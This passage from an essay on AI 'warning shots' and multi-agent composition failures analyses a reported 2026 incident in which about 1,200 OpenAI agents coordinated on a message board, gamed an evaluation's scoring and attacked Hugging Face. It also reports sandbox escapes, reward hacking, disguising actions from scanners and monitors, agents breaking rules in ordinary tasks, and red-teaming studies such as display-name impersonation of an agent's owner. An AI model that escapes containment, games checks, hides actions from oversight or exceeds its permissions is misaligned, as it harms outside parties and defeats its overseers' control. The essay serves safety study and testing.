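The incident met only some of the five conditions. The smaller failure happened and people noticed it, but they traced only part of the cause. OpenAI found the software flaw, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. OpenAI closed the route the agents had used, but the agents still faced impossible tasks and found another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

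Wiping the service during the rebuild erased the old messages but did not undo what agents had learned in training. The research model behind most of the attack had gone through training while the first message board existed. OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for using improvised channels, and thinks this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to them later. In the nuclear and cloud failures, by contrast, a fault in one part of the system did not teach the other parts to repeat it.

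Another part of OpenAI was handling a similar problem better. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, staff told it to post its results only on an internal chat service. The contest's instructions were to submit results publicly, and after an hour the model found a way out of its sandbox and did so. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem and disguised its activity from a security scanner.

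OpenAI paused access to this model, built new tests from its failures, and trained it to remember instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions, since each step can seem acceptable alone. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those still missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. The process worked much as defenders of the engineering loop say it does.

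OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the same day it connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. It reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since access resumed. During those weeks, other agents had broken into another company from a research environment where OpenAI had little monitoring of that kind. AWS had the same trouble after its 2015 repair, but OpenAI's two problems overlapped.

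An even earlier public sign came in December 2025, when researchers working with ROME, an agent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reported that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission, according to Hindustan Times. Other developers could have taken this as a reason to look for unauthorised behaviour in their own training runs.

### Twelve hundred agents and a check that did not exist

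METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account of the attack. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may misbehave.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can use a given software flaw to break into a target program. Some of the tasks, perhaps 30% to 40% according to ExploitGym's creators, are impossible because the flaw can't be used to break in. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

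OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work in isolation. On 8 July, one with an impossible task posted a request for help on what became the main message board. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Those agents were still a small minority, at most about 6% of the total if OpenAI started at least 20,000.

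To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret string, called a flag, that was supposed to prove it had broken in. Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to produce flags without breaking in. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the scoring software to examine their records and reject flags they had not earned. They spent days trying to fool this check, although OpenAI had not switched one on and an agent could have got full marks just by submitting the flag. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's report gives more weight to another motive, which was to find solutions to the tasks.

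The group was surprisingly organised. One coordinating agent sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through others. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing so that the rest could learn from the result. But the agents also duplicated work and got into disputes.

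On 11 July, most of the agents on the board began attacking Hugging Face. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active for some hours joined in, although their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. They ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and copied four private code repositories.

The attack then subsided, and nobody outside OpenAI has explained why. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators that METR identified. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Three days later, it announced the intrusion, having reported it to law enforcement but not knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

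OpenAI discovered its own part only through an alert on 19 July about agents that were also breaking into its own systems. The next day, OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings and saw the same stolen credentials in both investigations. Neither company could have settled the matter so quickly from its own records alone.

METR's account has limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and examined mainly the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. There was so much material that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, and agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR found many mistakes in this analysis and could not rule out that the model had misled it. The messages, Hugging Face's findings and OpenAI's records support the overall sequence of events well, but finer points, such as how much coordination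 helped the agents, are less certain.

### Faulty models or a faulty combination

Whether the attack on Hugging Face was a composition failure affects what developers should repair.

OpenAI found good evidence in its investigation that the models themselves were at fault. Cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the attack. In one training task, an agent had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original, submitted the copy and received a reward, so training strengthened the behaviour. Agents also probed the systems around them more often as training went on. None of this behaviour required several agents working together. The model that made a public submission against instructions and the agent with the impossible spreadsheet were both working alone.

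The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. OpenAI has not published how many agents of each kind it started, so these shares don't show which model was more likely to join. They therefore don't show whether the research model's training made it more likely to join, even though OpenAI describes the two models as comparable in scale.

Other evidence points to the combination. METR thinks the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone, though it ran no experiment to confirm this. The group's existence also depended on numbers. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 would think of starting a message board, and that others join once they see it. If a developer tests a single agent 1,000 times, it has only about a 10% chance of seeing one start a board. If it runs 20,000 agents at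 once on a shared service, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{20{,}000} \approx 86\%.$$

The numbers are invented, but something similar seems to have happened. METR found that other agents had started a different board about five hours before the main one.

The evaluation's design also contributed. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Removing the impossible tasks might have prevented most of the traffic without any change to the models.

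Ordinary product safeguards might also have helped. OpenAI had switched several of them off to measure what the models could do. In tests after the incident, it found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them. If that reduction applied to each agent separately, about 12 agents would have taken part instead of 1,200, and they might never have found each other. This result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI itself, and a model that behaves well only with the right instructions is still a risk wherever someone leaves them out.

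The agents' willingness to break out seems to have been a component failure, and the scale of the attack a composition failure. Tests of single agents could reveal that willingness, and by July they had. They would not have shown hundreds of agents dividing up an attack on another company. A developer who only isolates the agents from each other would probably have smaller incidents but still have unsafe models, since in July two agents separately broke out of their sandboxes before either reached Hugging Face.

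Training connected the two faults. The shared service let agents cooperate, training rewarded some of that cooperation, and the next agents were more ready to look for ways to cooperate. An engineer who inspected the finished model would have found a flaw in that component, but the infrastructure had partly caused it.

All the evidence on training comes from OpenAI. Before the attack reports came out, according to The Decoder, METR had called for independent investigations into questions such as whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address its causes. METR's own investigation at OpenAI covered neither question. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of circumstances. That may be true of the attack itself, but impossible tasks, persistent agents and shared services had been occurring together at OpenAI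 since May.

### Pauses, restarts and the September incident

OpenAI began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July. The next day it blocked the evaluation completely and cut most of the research environment's outside connections. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI wrote that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August on models meant for release, and had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI had found the cheating during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards.

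OpenAI also set deadlines for responding to alerts. Automatic monitors now check the agents' reasoning and actions in more of its research, and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. On 11 July, about eleven and a half hours passed between the agents' first extraction of private data from Hugging Face and their first command on its servers, so a response within an hour could have prevented much of the damage. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but it is easier to design an alarm for an attack that has already happened, and METR did not test the claim.

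The company has also begun rewarding models for recognising that a task is broken and stopping. This addresses the cause more directly than stronger containment does, because it would still help when an agent finds a gap in the containment that developers don't know about.

On 20 September, 23 days after the largest training run was allowed to start, another research model gained limited access to the internet during training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the model exploited a configuration error. OpenAI's August plan had already called for strict limits on outside connections. That work was either unfinished or had left a gap, so training had restarted before the repair was complete.

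The response was much better than in July. OpenAI detected the incident the same day, contained it, and paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them leave sandboxes, reach the internet and communicate where they should not have been able to. OpenAI then fixed these problems. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, describes the new setup as offline, with several layers of isolation.

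Two months after the attack on Hugging Face, and after two rounds of repairs, the environment still had several ways out that nobody at OpenAI knew about. The company found them only by deliberately searching for them.

Anthropic responded similarly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, on 31 August, it wrote that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. No law required these pauses, and both companies lost time to them in a very competitive market. The pauses are evidence that the fourth condition can hold even when outsiders bear much of the harm, at least for companies under intense public scrutiny.

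On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given. Shelving a launch means giving up revenue, so it is stronger evidence of caution than a promise. However, the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Withholding a model from customers does not prevent incidents that begin inside the laboratory unless the laboratory also restricts its own use of the model.

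### What came out in October and November

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more unauthorised actions by its agents, including the false tip to the Philadelphia police. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents had also submitted a federal form after being told not to, and had got data from a state website without paying for it. These actions are much less dramatic than an attack by 700 agents, but they show the same willingness to go past a limit, in ordinary tasks that few people would think to check.

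By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which it found by reviewing past records after the July attack. Some of the organisations may have known already, as Hugging Face did, but many may have first learned of it from OpenAI. OpenAI found these smaller failures only after the large one, too late for them to serve as a warning.

METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times says one of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

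OpenAI's own tests uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Its maintainers had corrected the underlying mistake in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem. But they did not release a new version then, so users kept running the faulty one until after OpenAI reported the flaw. After Davis-Besse, too, a remedy existed but had not reached the people at risk.

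In another case, an earlier fix may have caused the fault. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, so this was a near miss. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, according to Hindustan Times. If so, the case resembles the trading pauses of 2015.

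The lesson about impossible tasks also seems to have spread slowly. In October, the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents a deliberately impossible task, finding answers to problems that did not exist in a mathematics benchmark, and told them never to give up. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian article relaying a report by BleepingComputer, says that about 40 agents began probing the real website of Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark. They sent more than 36,000 requests to a test address in three hours. After the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents went back to the real one. Trajectory Labs said the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm that. Trajectory Labs did not contain the behaviour, even though it was studying it and OpenAI had published the connection between impossible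 tasks and break-outs two months earlier.

Public alarm has sometimes gone beyond the evidence. When computer failures hit Microsoft, the US aviation authority, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase in November, the Homeland Security Secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligent AI might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports more ordinary explanations, including a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. A firm that wrongly blamed AI agents for such a failure would try to fix the wrong problem.

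### Survivable failures and borrowed luck

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack "a warning shot for us and the world", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. The warning arguably worked. Every company in the table survived. OpenAI took nine days to notice an incident in July but less than one to notice another in September, which did far less harm. The company also withdrew a model, paused training twice, opened its records to outside investigators and published enough for other developers to check their own systems. TechRadar's article, whose author works for the security company Forescout, adds that tests exposed these weaknesses before criminals could use the same methods widely.

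The incidents also count against the strongest form of the claim that the worst failures come without warning. OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking on its own initiative. But at least four earlier incidents, all with much the same cause, had occurred in the 60 days before it. Staff had seen some of them when they happened, so the connection is not based only on hindsight.

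The way the attack ended is less reassuring. OpenAI did not stop it. Hugging Face caught it, but only after most of the agents had stopped for unknown reasons, and a smaller company with weaker security might have noticed nothing. If the coordinating agents had kept running for another week, the first loss might have been much larger. The attack was survivable, but that is little evidence that anyone had controlled it well.

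The agents were also learning to interfere with the evidence. METR found disguised actions in at least 7% of the records it examined. All were small, obvious tests meant to deceive the scoring software, not people. But METR could not rule out subtler cases, and agents that are better at disguising their actions could cause failures that investigators cannot see in the records. The engineering loop would then stop at the second condition, even though the number of failures had not fallen. Wentworth expected training to hide problems, but in these cases the agents themselves tried to hide what they had done.

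The other reason for doubt is that incidents recurred after repairs. OpenAI repaired the package service in early July, and agents escaped again within two days. It overhauled the research environment in August, and a model escaped in September. Each repair fixed real faults, but each incident used a different gap, much as one would expect when a system has many gaps and agents keep searching for them. Checking new controls against the last incident, as three American agencies recommend, would therefore help only partly.

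Better detection has so far made up for incomplete prevention, which works as long as people can respond faster than the damage spreads. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of this kind could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, IBTimes UK reports. His company sells such models, and other experts may well consider his timeline too short. The September incident came 62 days after OpenAI discovered its part in the July attack. If Amodei is right and incidents continue at that pace, developers would have roughly three to six more rounds of failure and repair.

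## Whether testing can produce warnings that deployment does not

If developers have only a few rounds of failure and repair left, they could create more by making systems fail on purpose where failure would do little harm. OpenAI did this in September when it set agents to look for ways out of its own research environments. The same approach might work for composition failures in general. Developers could first produce a failure many times in a laboratory, even one they could not recover from in deployment.

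Paul Christiano addressed this in a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Christiano says Yudkowsky often blurs two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first try that matters, and that they can learn nothing about it from experiments and failures before then. Christiano accepts the first but rejects the second, because researchers can build small models of the failures they fear and improve their methods by trial and error. But nothing forces a company to act on a laboratory failure, and researchers can't be sure that the small model resembles the real danger. Christiano concludes that these limits make the problem vastly harder for institutions, but not so much harder for science.

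An experiment can meet the first condition for a warning shot, a smaller failure that does bearable harm. It also helps with the next two conditions, because testers are already watching and can keep full records. But it gives people little reason to make the repair, and it adds the risk that a repair may work only in the laboratory. If an engineer improves the payment agent until it rejects forty forged test invoices, the agent may still accept other forgeries.

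### What a clean record can prove

The simplest test is to run a system many times, much as customers would, and count the failures. Suppose each run fails independently with probability $p$. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time comes from

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

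After 10,000 runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, or 300 in a million. If 10,000 firms each make 100 payments a day, a system with that record could still fail about 300 times a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about three million runs without a failure.

The same arithmetic applies to waiting for failures in deployment. Each day of use is another batch of runs, but the failures affect customers.

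The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the general argument in 1993, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Aviation authorities wanted the most critical functions of an airliner to fail less than once in a billion hours of flight, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that a good record is weak evidence by itself. Someone who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should give it only about an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing.

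The number of test runs needed grows with the number of combinations. Fifty services form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Testing each group of three 10,000 times would take 196 million runs, and the tester could still rule out only failure rates above 300 in a million for each group.

Upgrades then weaken the results. When a vendor changes one of the fifty services, 49 pairs and 1,176 groups of three contain a part that nobody has tested in that combination. If each service changes about once a month, at random times, a given group of three stays the same for only about ten days on average. Most upgrades change little and many services never interact, so the old results keep some value. But a tester who wants to rely on them needs evidence from outside the test record that this upgrade didn't matter.

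### Creating the rare conditions

Failures are often rare because the conditions that cause them are rare. In an earlier example, the payment agent paid a bill twice only when three unlikely events coincided. Suppose they coincide in one payment in 100,000, and the agent pays twice in half of those cases. A tester who runs 10,000 ordinary payments has about a 5% chance of seeing the failure. A tester who deliberately sets up all three events has a 99.9% chance of seeing it within ten payments.

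Those ten runs show that the fault exists and what triggers it, but not how often customers would encounter it. To estimate that, someone would have to use ordinary records to work out how often the three conditions coincide. An engineer who only wants to fix the fault can usually skip that step.

Engineers call this technique fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication faults between agents, gives the usual reason for it: many such faults are too rare, too dependent on timing, or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. Testers can also combine several hazards, invite people to attack the system, let it run for weeks, or put thousands of agents together. Long runs and large populations can expose failures that a short test of one agent could not. For example, the German pricing programs took about a year to raise margins, and OpenAI's agents could organise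 an attack only as a group.

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 kinds of fault into three multi-agent systems by altering prompts, rewriting an agent's output before it reached its destination, and sending messages to the wrong place or too many times. In these experiments, GPT-5 did worse than a weaker model when told to trust another agent unconditionally. In one illustration, a user wants a silk scarf and the injected fault changes the order to wool socks. The shop has no wool socks, so the agent buys a wool scarf and reports that it has ordered a scarf.

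Robustness here means the share of the tasks a system could complete without a fault that it could still complete with the fault. MetaGPT, the simulated software company from the Berkeley study, scored more than 93% when messages were duplicated, looped or misdirected, because ordinary software filters its messages. Its score fell as low as zero when an agent was instructed to trust another agent completely, and to 44% in the worst case when its plans were faulty. Table-Critic, which answers questions about tables and has one agent send faulty work back for revision, stayed above 89% when its plans were faulty.

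The payment agent's rule of paying complete requests from inside the firm is a milder form of unconditional trust. A tester could have changed the account number in the research agent's notes and checked whether the payment went out. The firm would then have had its warning without losing $8,400 to a fraudster.

The comparison between designs is limited because the three systems did different work. MetaGPT wrote code, Table-Critic answered questions, and Camel shopped on a simulated website. Each test was also run only once. Camel completed 38% of its tasks with GPT-5 when nothing was wrong, so it might have failed some of those on a second try by chance. A prompt that orders an agent to accept everything as truth is also cruder than most real mistakes. For these reasons, the study is better evidence of where a system fails than of how easily it fails.

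### Four hazards, separately and together

Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested whether hazards cause different failures in combination. They took 618 tasks from AppWorld, the environment of simulated apps that the Berkeley researchers also used, and made up to six versions of each. One version had no hazard, up to four had one hazard each, and the last had every hazard that suited the task. The user's instruction and the correct result never changed. The hazards were:

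- a request to change the task from someone with no authority to do so, such as a contact who emails the agent a different password for the user's account
- text in a record telling whoever reads it to do something unrelated
- a suggestion that the agent change something in an app outside the task
- an error message that leaves it unclear whether an action worked, so that repeating the action might perform it twice.

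Sixteen models, from small open ones to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, produced 202,290 runs. The table gives averages across the models. An agent made a false claim if it reported success on an unfinished task or described an action it had never taken.

| Version of the task | Tasks completed | Runs with a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| No hazard | 69.5% | 27.4% |
| Request without authority | 37.7% | 59.3% |
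| Instruction in a record | 62.8% | 30.9% |
| Suggestion to use another app | 53.6% | 28.8% |
| Unclear error | 56.6% | 39.8% |
| All hazards together | 31.3% | 61.4% |

False claims rose from 27.4% to 61.4% of runs when all the hazards were present. But the request without authority raised them to 59.3% by itself, so the combination added very little. Together, the hazards lowered the completion rate by 38.2 percentage points, less than the 67.3-point sum of their separate effects, probably because they often spoiled the same tasks.

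Of the failures that the researchers flagged in runs with all the hazards, 18.9% appeared in none of the matching runs with a single hazard. This is the best evidence for testing combinations, because a developer who had tested each hazard separately would have missed those failures.

Lia and Roy Dipta call this share an upper bound because they could not always observe what had happened. Chance may also inflate it. Suppose an agent makes a false claim in 30% of its runs, whatever the hazards. If it makes one in the combined run, there is a $0.7^4$, or 24%, chance that it makes none in the four single-hazard runs, and the combination would then seem to have caused the failure. Repeating each single-hazard run many times would show whether the cause was the combination or chance. For both reasons, the true share is probably below 18.9%, though it would have to be very small before a developer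 could ignore it.

The study provides stronger evidence against testing in a clean environment. Without hazards, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 92.4% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra 90.8%, so a buyer would have thought them about equal. With all the hazards, Gemini completed 27.5% and Astra 72.5%. The five models with the highest clean scores lost about 47 points on average, nearly twice as much as the five with the lowest. Strong agents read more of the messages around them, so they encounter more of the hazards.

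All of this concerns one agent in difficult surroundings. The hazards did not include requests from other AI agents, which are the most relevant to combined systems. Lia and Roy Dipta leave those for later work.

### Twenty people try to break six agents

Tests with prepared hazards include only the hazards somebody thought of. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead gave twenty AI researchers two weeks to trick or break six agents however they could. The agents were set up with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging accounts. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine and used email and the chat service Discord. The paper describes eleven cases of failure, one of them from after the two weeks, and five cases in which the agents resisted or did better than expected.

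In one case, a researcher changed their Discord display name to match an agent's owner's. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent compared the permanent user IDs and refused to obey. The researcher then opened a private channel, where the agent could not see the earlier conversation. There it accepted the name, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave the researcher administrative access. Several people had tried to impersonate the owner and failed before this attempt succeeded.

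That is close to a pure composition failure. Discord lets people choose their display names, and the agent could check identities when it had the history it needed. The danger came from combining a service where names can change with an agent that starts afresh in each channel. Putting the owner's permanent user number into the agent's instructions would partly fix this, but only on Discord.

Another researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and to keep a link to the document in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, later added "holidays" with special rules. One holiday required the agent to try to get other agents to shut down, and it sent another agent a manipulative email. It also gave the link to a different agent without being asked. A test of a single agent could have revealed that it would obey the document, but not that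 the document could reach other agents through it.

The length of the experiment also mattered. A researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages, and they did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens, the small units of text that models process. One agent set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely. Someone who watched for only an hour would have seen a sensible discussion about coordination.

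Some of the successes look doubtful. When a stranger claimed to be the real owner of two agents and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts, both agents refused to believe it. But they checked by asking the account that was supposedly stolen, and then reassured each other. Both would have passed a test that recorded only whether they obeyed the stranger. Working together did help in another case, where one agent warned another that a researcher was asking them both for access to their files, and they agreed to be more careful.

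Shapira and colleagues claim only that these failures are possible, and one example is enough to prove that. They did not document every unsuccessful attempt, so we can't calculate how many tries a typical attack took. The warning also came rather late. OpenClaw was already in public use, and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had registered 2.6 million agents within weeks of opening. If someone had asked twenty people to look for problems before then, they could have found the same ones at little cost.

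### Measuring how close a safe answer came

Tests usually record a run without a failure as a zero, even if the system came close to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to recover some of this lost information. A question that gets a safe answer once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one the next time. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, estimated this chance for each question, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs or by asking the same question many times.

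A larger set of questions will usually contain a more dangerous one. Jones and colleagues found that the danger tends to grow along a regular curve. Let $Q(n)$ be the chance of a harmful answer that only one question in $n$ reaches or exceeds. For large $n$,

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-k},$$

where $c$ and $k$ come from the ten most dangerous questions in the test. Each tenfold increase in $n$ shrinks the logarithm by the same proportion.

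Suppose that one question in 100 has at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a harmful answer, and that one question in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. The logarithm of the chance shrinks by a third when questions become ten times rarer. If that pattern continues, one question in 10,000 will have at least about a 1 in 460 chance, and one in 100,000 at least about a 1 in 60 chance. A tester who asked 1,000 questions once each would almost certainly see only safe answers.

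Much of the study concerned requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the researchers used 900 questions to forecast the probability for the most dangerous of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. The method also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions on which a model might choose to seek power or avoid shutdown.

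A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the count of failures alone supports a weaker conclusion. After 900 runs without a failure, the $3/n$ rule can only put the failure rate below 1 in 300.

The experiments used individual Claude models from 2024, and their forecasts never extended more than a thousandfold beyond the test. Applying the method to combined systems would be harder, because a tester can't read the chance of a false payment directly from one model's output and would have to repeat whole runs. A forecast from 1,000 situations with 100 runs each would cost $50,000 at 50 cents a run. Testers could reduce that cost by no longer repeating questions that are clearly not among the most dangerous, as Jones and colleagues suggest.

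The method also assumes that future questions resemble the ones in the test. It may therefore warn of rare failures, but not of failures that arise when a firm connects a new service. After such a change, the old curve might not apply, and the firm would need a new test.

### What the tests leave out

Critics of testing can point out that designers test only for the faults they imagine. Jia and colleagues took their 15 faults from earlier research, so their tests left out any fault that nobody had described. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can disturb messages between agents, calls to models and calls to tools, but not yet workflows, memory or coordination, where many composition failures begin. *FLARE* (2026) uses fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of unusual inputs. But nobody has formally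 described the full range of a multi-agent system's behaviour, so nobody can calculate what share of it a set of tests has covered. Fuzzing also needs a rule for recognising a bad result, and the rules for agents are often scattered among prompts, comments and configuration files.

This objection is right that tests can't cover everything, but designers can find a failure without foreseeing it. They only have to think of a disturbance that triggers it. An AWS engineer who slowed one Enactor in a test, just because programs often run slowly, could have found the missing address without looking for it. Open-ended attacks add disturbances that the designers didn't think of. Testing will still miss failures that arise only from combinations neither method tries.

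A second problem is that agents may behave better when they can tell they are being tested. Some agents show signs of considering this possibility. One of the OpenClaw agents replied to the supposed owner, "If this is a test of whether I'll fall for social engineering: I won't." METR found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had spent days considering how the scoring software would evaluate them.

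If an agent recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those, 10,000 clean runs count as only 1,000, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 300 in a million to 3,000 in a million. Nobody knows the true percentage, so developers can't reliably correct for it. Testers can make recognition harder by replaying real tasks, and can compare the results with random checks of ordinary use. Tests of combined systems may be slightly harder to recognise, because a payment agent that sees only a form with four fields has little evidence that it is being tested. A failure in a test still counts even if the agent knew it was being tested, so the problem mostly affects how far developers can trust a pass.

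Tests at one firm also leave out the systems of other firms. In their 2025 report on risk analysis, Reid and colleagues assume that one organisation controls every agent and leave separately run systems to future work. In the example of the lost insurance claim, the hospital could have simulated the insurer only if it already knew the insurer's rules.

The hospital and the insurer could solve this by connecting test copies of their agents and exchanging invented claims. An authority could do the same for pricing programs, as Clark and Ershov suggest, and might see in a few days of simulated trading what took a year to appear at petrol stations. The obstacle is largely commercial, because a joint test reveals each firm's rules to the other, and the insurer gains from lost claims, so it has little reason to take part.

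The hardest objection to answer is that some connections don't exist until the system is running. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rest on assumptions that agents weaken. After testing, an agent may choose new tools or sources of information, and somebody may add more agents. An agent that keeps a memory also changes from week to week without any update. Testers may follow the whole procedure and still have little basis for predicting how the system will behave in use.

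Richard and colleagues conclude that tests can't support a broad claim about how such a system will behave, but can support narrower ones when the testing methods are mature. For example, testers may be able to show that a system works within a limited set of missions, or that software enforces a particular rule while the system runs. They also want test results to expire under specified conditions, and someone to be responsible for the uncertainty that remains.

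For the invoice system, this might mean a list of approved services that the payment agent can connect to, with software blocking any other connection until somebody has tested it. The testers would then have only a few known combinations to test, and could check that the block itself works. The firm would lose some of the flexibility that made it want agents. How much it should give up depends on what the agents can damage, and for a payment agent the loss seems small by comparison.

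### Small releases and artificial markets

Developers can release a system to a few users after laboratory testing and before full deployment. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with simulations and gradually increasing exposure to possible harm. A staged release involves real customers, real fraud and other firms' systems, so several of the objections above don't apply to it.

Suppose a vendor releases a new software agent to 10 firms for a month, then to 100 for a month, then to 1,000 for a month, and finally to 10,000. If a fault causes each firm's agent to fail at a rate of 0.0001 times a day, the vendor can expect 0.03 failures in the first month, 0.3 in the second and 3 in the third. The chance of seeing at least one failure before the last stage, while nine-tenths of the customers still don't have the software, is about 96%. If the fault is a thousand times rarer, that chance falls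 to about 1 in 300, and the staged release gives almost no protection.

A month may also be too short. The German stations would have passed every stage, because their margins would not yet have begun to rise. If a fault appears only when 5,000 agents interact, the first three stages can't reveal it, and in the fourth everybody gets the software at once.

Staged release also depends on small releases doing little harm. This is usually true of false invoices, but not of a one-shot failure that a single agent could start, because even a release to ten firms could cause it. The vendor can sometimes keep the harm small by limiting what each agent may do, for instance by capping payments at $500 in the first month. Where no such limit is possible, the first trial has to take place outside deployment.

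Tomašev and colleagues propose sandbox economies as a safeguard against patchwork AGI. These are artificial markets in which agents deal with one another under enforced rules, transactions are recorded, and barriers separate the market from the real economy. Such a market would also be good for experiments. Researchers could put 10,000 agents in it, send them all the same forged invoice, let the market collapse, and restart it the next day.

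The weakness of a simulated market is that it isn't fully realistic. Simulated customers don't complain, and simulated fraudsters use only the attacks that researchers or models have given them. Tomašev and colleagues allow for partly closed markets, which would let in some real people and real money. Letting in more of either makes the results more informative but mistakes more harmful, so a partly closed market begins to resemble a staged release. Even a fully closed market needs strong barriers, since several of this year's incidents began in evaluations.

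The two methods suit different failures, and a careful developer would use both. They would start with the sandbox, to test for failures that involve crowds, take a long time to develop, or would cause unbearable losses in reality. They would then use a small release to look for what the sandbox left out, and engineers could add whatever they found to the sandbox. If surprises in the small releases become rarer over several products, the sandbox is probably improving. If they don't, developers have little reason to trust the sandbox about failures too dangerous to look for in a small release.

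### Predictions before the event

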